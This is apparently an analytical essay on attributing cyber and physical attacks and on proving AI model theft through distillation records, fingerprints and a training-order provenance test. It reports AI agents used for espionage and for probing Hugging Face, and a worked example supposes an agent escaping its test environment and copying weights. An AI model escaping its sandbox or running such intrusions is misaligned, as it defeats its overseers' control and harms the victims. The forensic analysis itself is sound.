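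Kaspersky then found what looked like proof of a link to Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden block called the Rich header to most Windows programs, and it lists the tools used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component was identical to one in a known Lazarus program, and Kaspersky had never seen it in any other file.

Some of the researchers still had doubts, because the attack did not fit Lazarus's habits or interests. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of 30 characters or more, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". Kim Jong-un's sister was at the opening ceremony, which made it an odd event for North Korea to attack. So the researchers compared the header with the rest of the program and found that the header had been copied from a Lazarus file. According to Securelist, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old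 version of Microsoft's tools, but the program itself had been written with the 2010 version and referred to a component that did not exist in the days of Visual Studio 6.

A second copy of the file-erasing program, which had a genuine header, confirmed this. It was timestamped 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack, well over an hour after the attackers had hit the hotels, and lacked the first copy's 60-minute delay. The attackers had apparently rebuilt the program in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

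Copying the header took the attackers very little effort, and it was the most specific match that anyone had found. Investigators are most likely to be misled by evidence that is both specific and easy to copy. Kaspersky's researchers avoided the mistake because they thought the match was too good to be true and checked whether it agreed with the rest of the program. Investigators can make the same check on any trace that seems to settle a case.

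In Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, the Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov says he was "100%" confident that Lazarus was not responsible. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty. Finding the forgery removed the main reason to suspect Lazarus, but Lazarus could in principle have planted a clumsy forgery itself. Kaspersky considered this in its article and found it unlikely, since Lazarus could not have known whether researchers would be able to spot it.

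Clearing one group did not identify the attacker. Kaspersky noticed that some of the attackers' habits resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but it wondered whether somebody was trying to frame Sofacy too. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated research centre, lists a British government statement that publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack.

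Traces that nobody would have thought to forge can be more useful. In fast16, SentinelLABS found markers of a programming style used on Unix computers in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggested that experienced engineers from a government or military setting wrote it. The name fast16 also appeared in a US National Security Agency list, leaked in 2017, of programs that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, with a note to carry on as if there were nothing to see. A forger would have had to plant the name years before anyone publicly described the software, which seems unlikely.

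The list shows that the agency knew about fast16 and was not worried by it, as we would expect if it belonged to the United States or an ally. SentinelLABS did not name a country. The security blog Reversemode (2026) treats American or Israeli involvement as plausible, while Schneier (2026) calls it "probably US in origin" in *Fast16 Malware*. His "probably" seems about right if the alternative is a close American ally.

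### When AI writes the code or runs the attack

AI has made an attacker's coding style and skill less reliable clues. The attacker's working hours are still useful when people make some of the decisions, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude. But the times of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face intrusion are no guide to where OpenAI's staff live. In a fully automated attack, the only times that reflect a person's schedule may be when someone set up the agents, paid for them or collected the results.

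Agents have recognisable habits, which helped researchers link the May 2026 probing of Hugging Face to OpenAI, but every copy of a model may share the same habits. If a model is available only inside one company, matching an agent's habits to that model is strong evidence about who ran it. If anyone can buy access to the model, any of thousands of customers could have run the agent, and investigators need the provider's logs to identify which one did.

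An AI could also help a forger avoid contradictions like the one that exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer, because it can do the tedious work of checking that many small details agree. It can do the same for investigators. It is unclear which side gains more, but investigators should give a consistent set of stylistic clues less weight than they would have in 2018.

AI does less to hide who paid for an operation or why they chose the target. If the attacker used a hosted model, the instructions in the provider's log can also reveal their language. This may be why several recent reports describe attackers as Russian-speaking or French-speaking without naming a country. Language is weak evidence on its own, though, because an attacker can use a translator.

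### Drones, fires and cut cables

In March 2026, drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack came the day after the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Six months later, Amazon said that it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that some customers lost their data permanently.

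This was clearly not an ordinary fault, and the timing left few plausible culprits. Physical attacks also leave evidence that is harder to fake than most digital evidence. A hacker can route traffic through five countries for a few dollars, but a drone has to take off somewhere within range, and radar may record its path. Its debris includes engines, electronics and serial numbers, which can identify the manufacturer but not always who launched it, because states sell and give drones to others, and a drone can take an indirect route.

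A claim of responsibility is weaker evidence, although it can seem like a confession. An attacker may exaggerate what it did, a group may take credit for somebody else's attack, and a state may protect itself by letting an ally claim its attack. In September 2019 Yemen's Houthi movement claimed a drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants. United Nations experts later concluded that the Houthis had not launched it, partly because the weapons had approached from the north and Yemen is to the south.

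In July 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) and Al Bawaba's *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain* (2026) both reported this as a claim. The claim is good evidence that the Guards wanted credit, but it does not establish that missiles hit or destroyed the site. An outage can't settle the question either, because the March strikes had already damaged Amazon's operations there. Satellite images from before and after the claimed attack, or missile debris at the site, would be much better evidence.

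It can also be hard to tell whether a fire or a cut cable was sabotage or an accident. Data centres contain large batteries that can catch fire on their own. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public services offline. Fire investigators look for signs of arson such as fuel, a forced entry, or a fire that started in several places at once. These can establish arson, but to identify the arsonist investigators need camera footage, phone records or witnesses.

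Undersea cables break between 150 and 200 times a year, mostly because of fishing gear and ships' anchors. Ships broadcast their positions, so investigators can often find out which one passed over a cable when it failed, and a drag mark on the seabed can confirm it. Showing that the crew did it on purpose is much harder. In December 2024 Finland seized the tanker Eagle S after a power cable and several data cables broke in the Gulf of Finland. Prosecutors charged three of its officers, who said a technical fault had made the anchor drop. A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so the trial did not settle whether the officers had meant to cut the cables or whether any state had asked them to.

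## Showing that a model was stolen

Model theft is harder to notice than a severed cable because the company still has its model, and it may suspect nothing until a rival releases one that behaves like it. Investigators can then look for evidence in the company's records and in the suspect model. Most of the evidence behind the accusations of 2026 came from records that outsiders can't inspect. The most reliable statistical tests work on the suspect model, but they detect copied weights, whereas the accusations were about distillation.

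### Copied weights and copied answers

A thief who copies a model's weights may leave an unfamiliar login or a very large outgoing transfer in the company's logs. If the thief releases the model after training it a little further, its weights will still be close to the originals. A rival who distils the model uses its outputs to train another model with different weights, so comparing their weights won't show that the original was distilled.

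A developer can also download an open-weight model, train it further and present it as original work. The suspect model then contains the same kind of evidence as it would after a weight theft, even though nobody broke in.

| What happened | Where the evidence is | What comparing the weights shows | Rule it usually breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied secret weights | Logs of the intrusion or the insider's access; the suspect model | A close match, unless the thief retrained heavily | Laws on computer intrusion and trade secrets |
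| A rival trained on the model's answers | The provider's customer records; the suspect model's behaviour | Nothing | The provider's terms of service, and fraud law if the rival used false identities or stolen cards |
| A developer reused an open-weight model without credit | The suspect model | A close match | The model's licence |

Proof of distillation may establish only a breach of contract. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

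### What the provider's records show

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

The individual requests looked ordinary, so Anthropic had to recognise the campaigns from patterns across accounts. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst could come from an ordinary user. But when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all exercising the same narrow skill, somebody is probably building a training set. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

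Some of this evidence could have an innocent explanation. Companies that test models or process documents in bulk also send repetitive prompts, and because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, any Chinese business that wants to use it has to get around the restriction. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could guide a model's training, which is harder to explain as ordinary use.

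Anthropic says it tied the traffic to each firm using IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, the information that accompanies a request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it used metadata, infrastructure and the timing of the traffic, which fitted the firm's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

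The matches to named staff are the strongest evidence here. Timing is weaker, because many labs release models every few months and any keen customer might switch to a new model within a day. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It published none of the metadata, so outsiders know what kinds of evidence it had but can't check that evidence.

Staff at AI labs also use rival models for ordinary programming, so even a perfect match to a firm's staff would not prove the whole accusation. The accuser also has to show that the staff were collecting training data and that the firm trained a model on it. Providers normally can't see what happens to an answer after they send it, but they sometimes can when a lab also uses their model to help with training. In its September threat report, Anthropic says the Chinese firm SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software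 and to launch and monitor training runs, which would put the evidence in Claude's own logs. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models, but doesn't explain how it knows. It may have learned this from Claude's logs too, because Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal tools for developing models.

### How proxies hide the buyer

Labs in China mostly reached Claude through resellers. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

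Several labs may also share a reseller. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba were carrying requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. Crediting every exchange on those accounts to Alibaba would overstate its share. Anthropic has published no method for dividing such traffic, and its totals for Alibaba are hard to compare. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September it reported over 151 million for May to July. The periods only partly overlap, so both figures could be right, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is new traffic and how much is old traffic that Anthropic had since attributed to Alibaba.

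A lab can also buy transcripts that somebody else collected. Anthropic says SenseTime bought users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' chats. The provider's records of those conversations lead to the intermediary and its customers, so an investigator would need the vendor's sales records to find the lab.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest conversations, because the service offers only American models and none of MiniMax's own. That inference is weak because people in China can use Chinese models without a reseller, so any reseller there has reason to offer only foreign ones. MiniMax's ownership of the reseller would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish its evidence for that.

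### The American government's advisory

US officials accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling its Kimi K3 model from American ones. AI researchers objected that the officials had offered no evidence, and some credited Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not confirm the distillation (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

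The US government set out a fuller case on 8 September in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Being aware of a campaign is much less than ordering it, and the agencies gave no reason for the estimate where they stated it. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless.

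The agencies published their conclusions about each of the larger campaigns, including the American models involved, the period and the skills that the firm was trying to copy. But their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, addresses or documents, and don't explain how the agencies learned which answers went into which model. The agencies may have learned this from the American companies' logs or from intelligence sources that they want to protect.

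Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But their list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the stated period would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to use it.

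The agencies' claims also go beyond Anthropic's on one point. They say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its September report, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt on a Fable model it recounts is Zhipu's, which Zhipu eventually abandoned. The government may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish. The discrepancy doesn't show that the accusation is false, and Anthropic's records independently support much of it, but the lists are a poor basis for claims about particular models.

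The agencies also cite the scale and sophistication of distillation as evidence that it is the core of these companies' strategy. Scale alone can't show that. A few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train V3 before the final stages, but examples of reasoning can influence a model far more than their length suggests, so they could still matter a great deal. To find out how much, an investigator would need to train the model with and without the distilled data.

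### OpenAI's accusation

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company first saw suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, and by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. With so few prompts per user, an investigator who looked at one account at a time would probably have noticed nothing.

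OpenAI did not know whether all the activity was related, but said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster". It published no technical evidence or reasoning for the link to Moonshot, and told CyberScoop it would share nothing more "for security reasons".

The technique doesn't identify Moonshot either. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and Anthropic says that both Moonshot and DeepSeek used much the same technique against Claude. Moonshot is therefore a plausible suspect, but not the only one. OpenAI may well have had metadata as good as Anthropic's, but readers can't verify its attribution from what it published.

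### Marks in the suspect model

Investigators can also examine the suspect model for a *model fingerprint*, the usual term for a measurable feature that a model shares with the models derived from it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) requires that a fingerprint be absent from unrelated models (uniqueness) and remain after someone modifies the model (robustness).

Owners can plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, for example by training it to give a strange, fixed reply to a secret phrase. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the same reply, so a match is strong evidence that the model was copied. But the owner has to alter the model in advance, and a thief who learns the secret phrase can train the reply away. Owners can also mark the copies they give to customers. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model whose answers resembled those of models from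 the French company Mistral. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the mark also identifies which customer leaked it.

A watermark can sometimes pass through distillation. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on text with a word-choice watermark picks up a trace of the watermark. They could detect the trace with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The p-value is the probability of finding a trace at least that strong in a model that had never seen the watermarked text. This is one of the few methods that could connect a released model to the answers that a provider's logs describe, but it only works if the provider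 watermarked those answers when it generated them. Rewording the answers before training may also weaken the trace.

Natural fingerprints need no preparation. *TokenPrint* (2026) asks a model 250 fixed general-knowledge questions and records the words that its later layers favour for each. It then compares the lists from two models by their Jaccard overlap, the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten words with six in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. Models known to be related score higher on average, but *TokenPrint* warns that such evidence cannot reliably establish exact ancestry.

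*Stemma* (2026) needs only the suspect model's answers to questions. It notes that many earlier fingerprints depend on particular responses, which can change when someone adapts the model or changes its instructions, and it reports that its method separates related from unrelated models better than existing methods do. Methods of this type usually set the cut-off for declaring a match by trial and error. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this gives no rigorous statistical guarantee, so an investigator can't say how often it would lead to an innocent developer being accused.

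### A test based on the order of training

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether one model was derived from another, with a false-alarm rate that the investigator can calculate exactly. The test relies on the fact that models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random. A model derived from the owner's will therefore tend to assign higher probability to passages that came later in the owner's training run, while an unrelated model would do so only by chance.

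The owner runs the test in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of $n$ passages from the training data and note when the run reached each one, $t_i$.
2. Get the suspect model's probability for each passage, $\mu(x_i)$.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between $\log \mu(x_i)$ and $t_i$. It is close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.
4. Convert $\rho$ into a p-value with the statistic

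$$T = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If the suspect is unrelated, $T$ follows a known distribution, the t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom.

The correlations are small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With $\rho = 0.01$ and 10,000 passages, $T$ is about 1, and an unrelated model would score at least as high about one time in six. With a million passages, $T$ is about 10 and the p-value is around 10⁻²³. Some passages are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Dividing each probability by the one that an unrelated reference model assigns removes much of this noise and reduces the text needed about tenfold.

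Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models that other people had made by further training models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The 41 models had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, and their makers had used the common methods of further training, including averaging the weights of several models.

| An owner who flags a model if its p-value is below | Would wrongly flag | Would have caught |
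|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 unrelated model in 100 million | 35 of the 41 (85%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 unrelated model in 10,000 | at least 38 of the 41 (93%) |

For the Pythia models, the researchers ran three versions of the test and took the best result, so those p-values need multiplying by three, which makes little difference here. The three clearest misses were all among the smallest models, and further training had badly damaged their general ability to predict text. A thief could therefore escape the test with such training, but would end up with a much worse model.

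The test needs more queries when the suspect model has been retrained more heavily. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the data that the test used, and the test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 64 million tokens of queries. Another had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, and 256 million tokens of queries brought the p-value below 1 in 10,000. The test can also work when a service returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from the suspect's replies.

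Testing a piece of writing is much harder without access to the model that produced it. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another gave a p-value below 0.001 from only 320 tokens, but the experiment used very small models, and the test required retraining copies of the owner's model. It also stopped working after the stolen model was trained further on text amounting to as little as 1% of its original training data.

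The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model was almost certainly trained on the original version of its dataset (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), not the deduplicated version listed in its documentation.

The owner needs the training data in its original order, and few companies want to disclose it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an owner could show outside checkers only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia pages. But the checkers would also have to know that the order was genuine, because a dishonest owner could sort the passages by the suspect model's probabilities and claim that this was the training order, which would make any model look stolen. To rule this out, the owner could publish a hash of the ordered list when training ends, before any suspect model exists.

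A positive result means the suspect model depends on the owner's training run. If the owner had published the weights, it then matters what the licence allowed. If the owner had kept them secret, a positive result is very strong evidence of a leak or a theft. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test distilled models. A distilled model learns from the answers of the owner's model rather than starting from its weights, so it would probably carry a much fainter trace of the training order, if any. If Anthropic or OpenAI ran this test on a Chinese model and found nothing, that would not rule out distillation.

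### False leads

People often cite the name a model gives itself as evidence that it was stolen, but this evidence is weak. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is consistent with distillation, but ChatGPT's answers have been all over the web since 2022, and a model trained on web pages was probably trained on many of them. A year earlier, Google's Gemini Pro had told some people who asked in Chinese that it was a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and hardly anyone thinks Google stole Baidu's model. An operator can also instruct a model to use a different name. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

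Shared training data causes subtler mistakes in identifying stolen models. Developers draw on many of the same websites and datasets, and two firms may have bought the same transcripts from one vendor. Models with no common ancestor may therefore give similar answers and make similar errors. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its actual derivative.

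A tester may be talking to the wrong model. While Moonshot was passing some customers' requests to Claude, a researcher who tested "Kimi" through Moonshot's service might have found that it closely matched Claude, because some of the answers came from Claude. Where the weights are public, investigators should download them and test the model on their own computers.

Behavioural evidence can still be suggestive. In 2026 eight researchers examined Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for signs that the developers had trained them on the hidden reasoning of American models. One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack's *Stolen valor* that the models' behaviour was consistent with this but that "there's no proof". The researchers had only questioned the models and observed their behaviour, and outsiders can't conclude much more than Schaeffer did from answers alone. The finding about Kimi is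 stronger evidence when combined with Anthropic's records of Moonshot's traffic, because shared web data could explain the model's behaviour but not the accounts in those records.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models' attention mechanisms, the part of a model that relates words to one another. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was 0.927, which the group called extraordinary.

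Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Critics also pointed out that some of the code released with Pangu carried an Alibaba copyright notice. The notice shows that Huawei reused Alibaba's published code for running models, which the licence permits with credit, but it doesn't show that Huawei used Alibaba's weights.

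The correlation of 0.927 was weaker evidence than it looked. A reply on GitHub reported that the same method gave about 0.87 for an older Qwen model and one from Baichuan, another Chinese developer, and about 0.84 for the Baichuan model and Pangu. Many models have similar profiles because developers use similar designs and training recipes. HonestAGI made too few comparisons to establish how often unrelated models of similar design score as high as 0.927. By contrast, a correlation of 0.01 can be overwhelming evidence in the training-order test, because its designers know exactly what correlations chance would produce.

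An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had repackaged Qwen models. An insider's account could be the best evidence in the case, but outsiders could not verify this one. The author could be someone with a grudge or an honest employee with good reason to stay anonymous. Alibaba is in the best position to resolve the question because Huawei published Pangu's weights and Alibaba should still have a record of the order in which Qwen was trained on its data.

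### How often a flagged model is innocent

Even a good test can mislead when an investigator applies it to many models. Suppose that 2 of 200 models derive from the owner's, and that a test catches 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. On average it flags 1.9 of the 2 derived models and 1.98 of the 198 unrelated ones. The probability that a flagged model is derived is then

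$$\frac{1.9}{1.9 + 1.98} \approx 49\%$$

A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. It would also flag about 1.8 of the derived models but only 0.02 of the unrelated ones, so a model flagged by both tests would have about a 99% probability of being derived.

Fingerprint tests are rarely independent. Two tests that both compare answers to general-knowledge questions may both wrongly flag unrelated models because of shared web data. If the second test also flagged 30% of the unrelated models that the first had flagged, about 0.6 of them would remain on average, and the probability would be only 75%. If it repeated all of the first test's mistakes, it would add nothing.

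A test with fewer false alarms avoids the problem. With a cut-off that allows 1 false alarm in 10,000, the training-order test would wrongly flag an average of about 0.02 models among the 198 unrelated ones. If it also caught 93% of the derived models, as it did in the experiments, a single flag would mean about a 99% probability that the flagged model was derived.

The conclusion also depends on how likely copying seemed before the test. If a provider's logs already suggested a 50% chance that one particular firm had copied the model, a flag from the original 95% test would be enough to raise that to 99%. Logs and fingerprints tend to fail for different reasons. A reseller's mixed traffic can mislead an investigator about who bought the answers, but it can't put a watermark into a rival's model, and shared web data can't create a payment record.

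## Why reasoning by elimination misleads

Investigators who have no direct evidence against anyone often name a culprit by ruling out everybody else. They reason that it was A, B or C, and that it wasn't A or B, so it was C. This argument is valid, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. It goes wrong when a premise is false, either because the real culprit was never on the list or because the investigators cleared somebody by mistake. Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

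### A worked example

Suppose someone has copied an AI company's model weights to a rented server. Before looking at the evidence, investigators assign a 40% probability to a state, 30% to a criminal gang, 15% to an insider and 10% to an escaped agent (one of the company's own AI agents that got out of its test environment and acted without orders). They reserve the last 5% for the residual hypothesis, the possibility that the true explanation is not on their list.

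They search for traces of the state, the gang and the insider, and find none. Each search would miss a guilty party one time in five, and none would implicate an innocent one. The escaped agent is now the only listed suspect left. To find how likely it is, the investigators multiply the odds of each suspect they searched for by the chance that the search would have missed it, and leave the other odds alone:

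$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.05 + 0.2 \times (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15)} = \frac{0.10}{0.32} \approx 31\%$$

| Suspect | Before the searches | After searches that miss one in five | After perfect searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Criminal gang | 30% | 19% | 0% |
| Insider | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| Escaped agent | 10% | 31% | 67% |
| Something unlisted | 5% | 16% | 33% |

So the escaped agent is the leading suspect, but it is probably innocent. Even if perfect searches cleared every other named suspect, the agent's probability would rise only to 67%, because clearing a suspect raises the probabilities of the agent and the residual hypothesis by the same factor. The agent therefore stays twice as likely as the residual, however many other suspects the investigators clear. To get past 67%, they need evidence about the agent itself, such as a transcript that shows it copying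 the files.

If they look for that transcript and find nothing, with the same one-in-five chance of missing it, the agent's probability drops to 8%. The state is again the most likely explanation at 33%, and the residual rises to 21%, about four times its starting value.

### Suspects missing from the list

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a general version of this objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He criticised the practice of believing whichever available explanation best fits the evidence, because that explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. Comparing explanations ranks them against one another, but to conclude that the top-ranked one is probably true, we also need a reason to think that the true explanation was among those compared.

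Investigators can complete the list by adding "none of these" to cover explanations that nobody has thought of, but they can't easily say how probable the evidence would be under such an explanation. The worked example assumes that an unlisted culprit would have left nothing for the three searches to find, and the 5% is itself a guess.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), P. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, suggests basing that guess on the historical record. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported as well as their own, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of a parent's body shed particles that passed to the offspring. He seems not to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same hereditary material.

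Investigators have an easier task than Darwin did, since most culprits belong to familiar kinds. They could still check closed cases to see how often the answer was on the first list. Hugging Face's first account of the July 2026 intrusion named two possible kinds of model, and neither was correct. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but for incidents involving AI agents, which few people have investigated, 5% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the list omits the answer.

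People also tend to neglect whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of possible reasons a car would not start and asked them to estimate the probability of each. When the researchers removed several causes from the diagram, people should have moved the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

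A common argument about AI incidents is that an attack was too fast for a human, so a rogue AI must have done it. This argument considers too few explanations. Speed rules out a person typing each command, but not a person who wrote a script or told an agent what to attack, as people did in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude.

An attack's failure to match any known group doesn't show that a state was behind it. Security firms build their lists of known groups from past intrusions, and many of those groups work for states. A failure to match therefore counts against known state groups as much as against known gangs, and it leaves every new gang and lone criminal as a suspect. AI has also weakened the older argument that only a state had the skill.

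### Suspects cleared by mistake

Finding no trace of a suspect is evidence of innocence only if a guilty party would probably have left a trace where investigators searched. If a machine keeps its logs for 24 hours and the intrusion happened last week, an empty log isn't evidence of anyone's innocence. A state's hackers also probably hide better than a gang does, so a search is more likely to miss them. Suppose that, in the example, the search for the state would miss it half the time if it were guilty, while the other two searches would each miss a guilty suspect one time in five. The state's probability then rises from 40% to 45%, even though investigators found no trace of it, because the other two searches were more thorough.

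Several exclusions may also depend on one source. Suppose all three searches used the same access log, and there is a one-in-four chance that the intruder edited it to show nothing, no matter who was guilty. For each of the three suspects, the chance that the search would find nothing even if they were guilty then rises from 20% to 40%. The probability that the escaped agent was responsible falls to 20%, and the state is again the most likely culprit at 33%. Searching the same log again won't help, because it would repeat the same errors.

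The inference "the developer denies it, so a user did it" is weak because it relies entirely on one company's word and records. A company can be sincere but wrong. On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI's staff could have sincerely denied any part in it, since they had not yet connected it with their own agents. Even when a denial is true, the culprit may not be an ordinary user. A thief may be running a stolen copy of the weights, or a service may have passed off another company's model as the developer's.

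Planted evidence can also lead investigators to clear the guilty party. This mistake is harder to notice than a wrong accusation prompted by false flags in malware, because investigators tend to stop looking at people they have cleared. An insider could schedule files to be copied during their own flight. The flight would show that the insider wasn't typing at the time, but it wouldn't rule out a scheduled job. Someone running an agent could slow it to a human pace and keep it to office hours. Investigators should ask how hard it would have been for a guilty party to produce the same evidence.

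### "Havana syndrome"

American intelligence agencies have spent years investigating whether a foreign state attacked US officials, and people have argued by elimination both for and against an attack. In late 2016, US diplomats in Havana began reporting vertigo and extreme headaches, often after hearing a sharp, localised sound. Officials in other countries later reported similar episodes, which the US government calls anomalous health incidents.

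Reasoning by elimination at first led officials to suspect an attack. Early medical studies found what looked like a new syndrome, or injuries like those from a blow to the head, and officials thought natural or environmental causes were unlikely to explain them. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023), which gave the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, those medical opinions were a central part of the case for an outside cause. Other researchers then found weaknesses in the studies' methods, and a review of early data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found no consistent set of injuries. The case against natural causes had depended heavily on this one body of medical work.

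The 2023 assessment then argued largely the other way. The agencies looked for signs of a foreign adversary, for a weapon that could cause the symptoms and for a common pattern of injury, but found none of these. Five of the seven agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, and the other two "unlikely", with low confidence. The assessment concluded that the symptoms probably came from existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors.

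Some of the evidence went beyond elimination. The agencies had identified medical, environmental and social factors that could plausibly explain many of the reports. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location and still found no adversary activity, which should count as evidence against adversary involvement. But one agency found the evidence less compelling because the intelligence community had failed to detect some adversaries' activities, which raises doubt about how often such searches miss. The seven agencies also reviewed much the same evidence, so their opinions were not independent.

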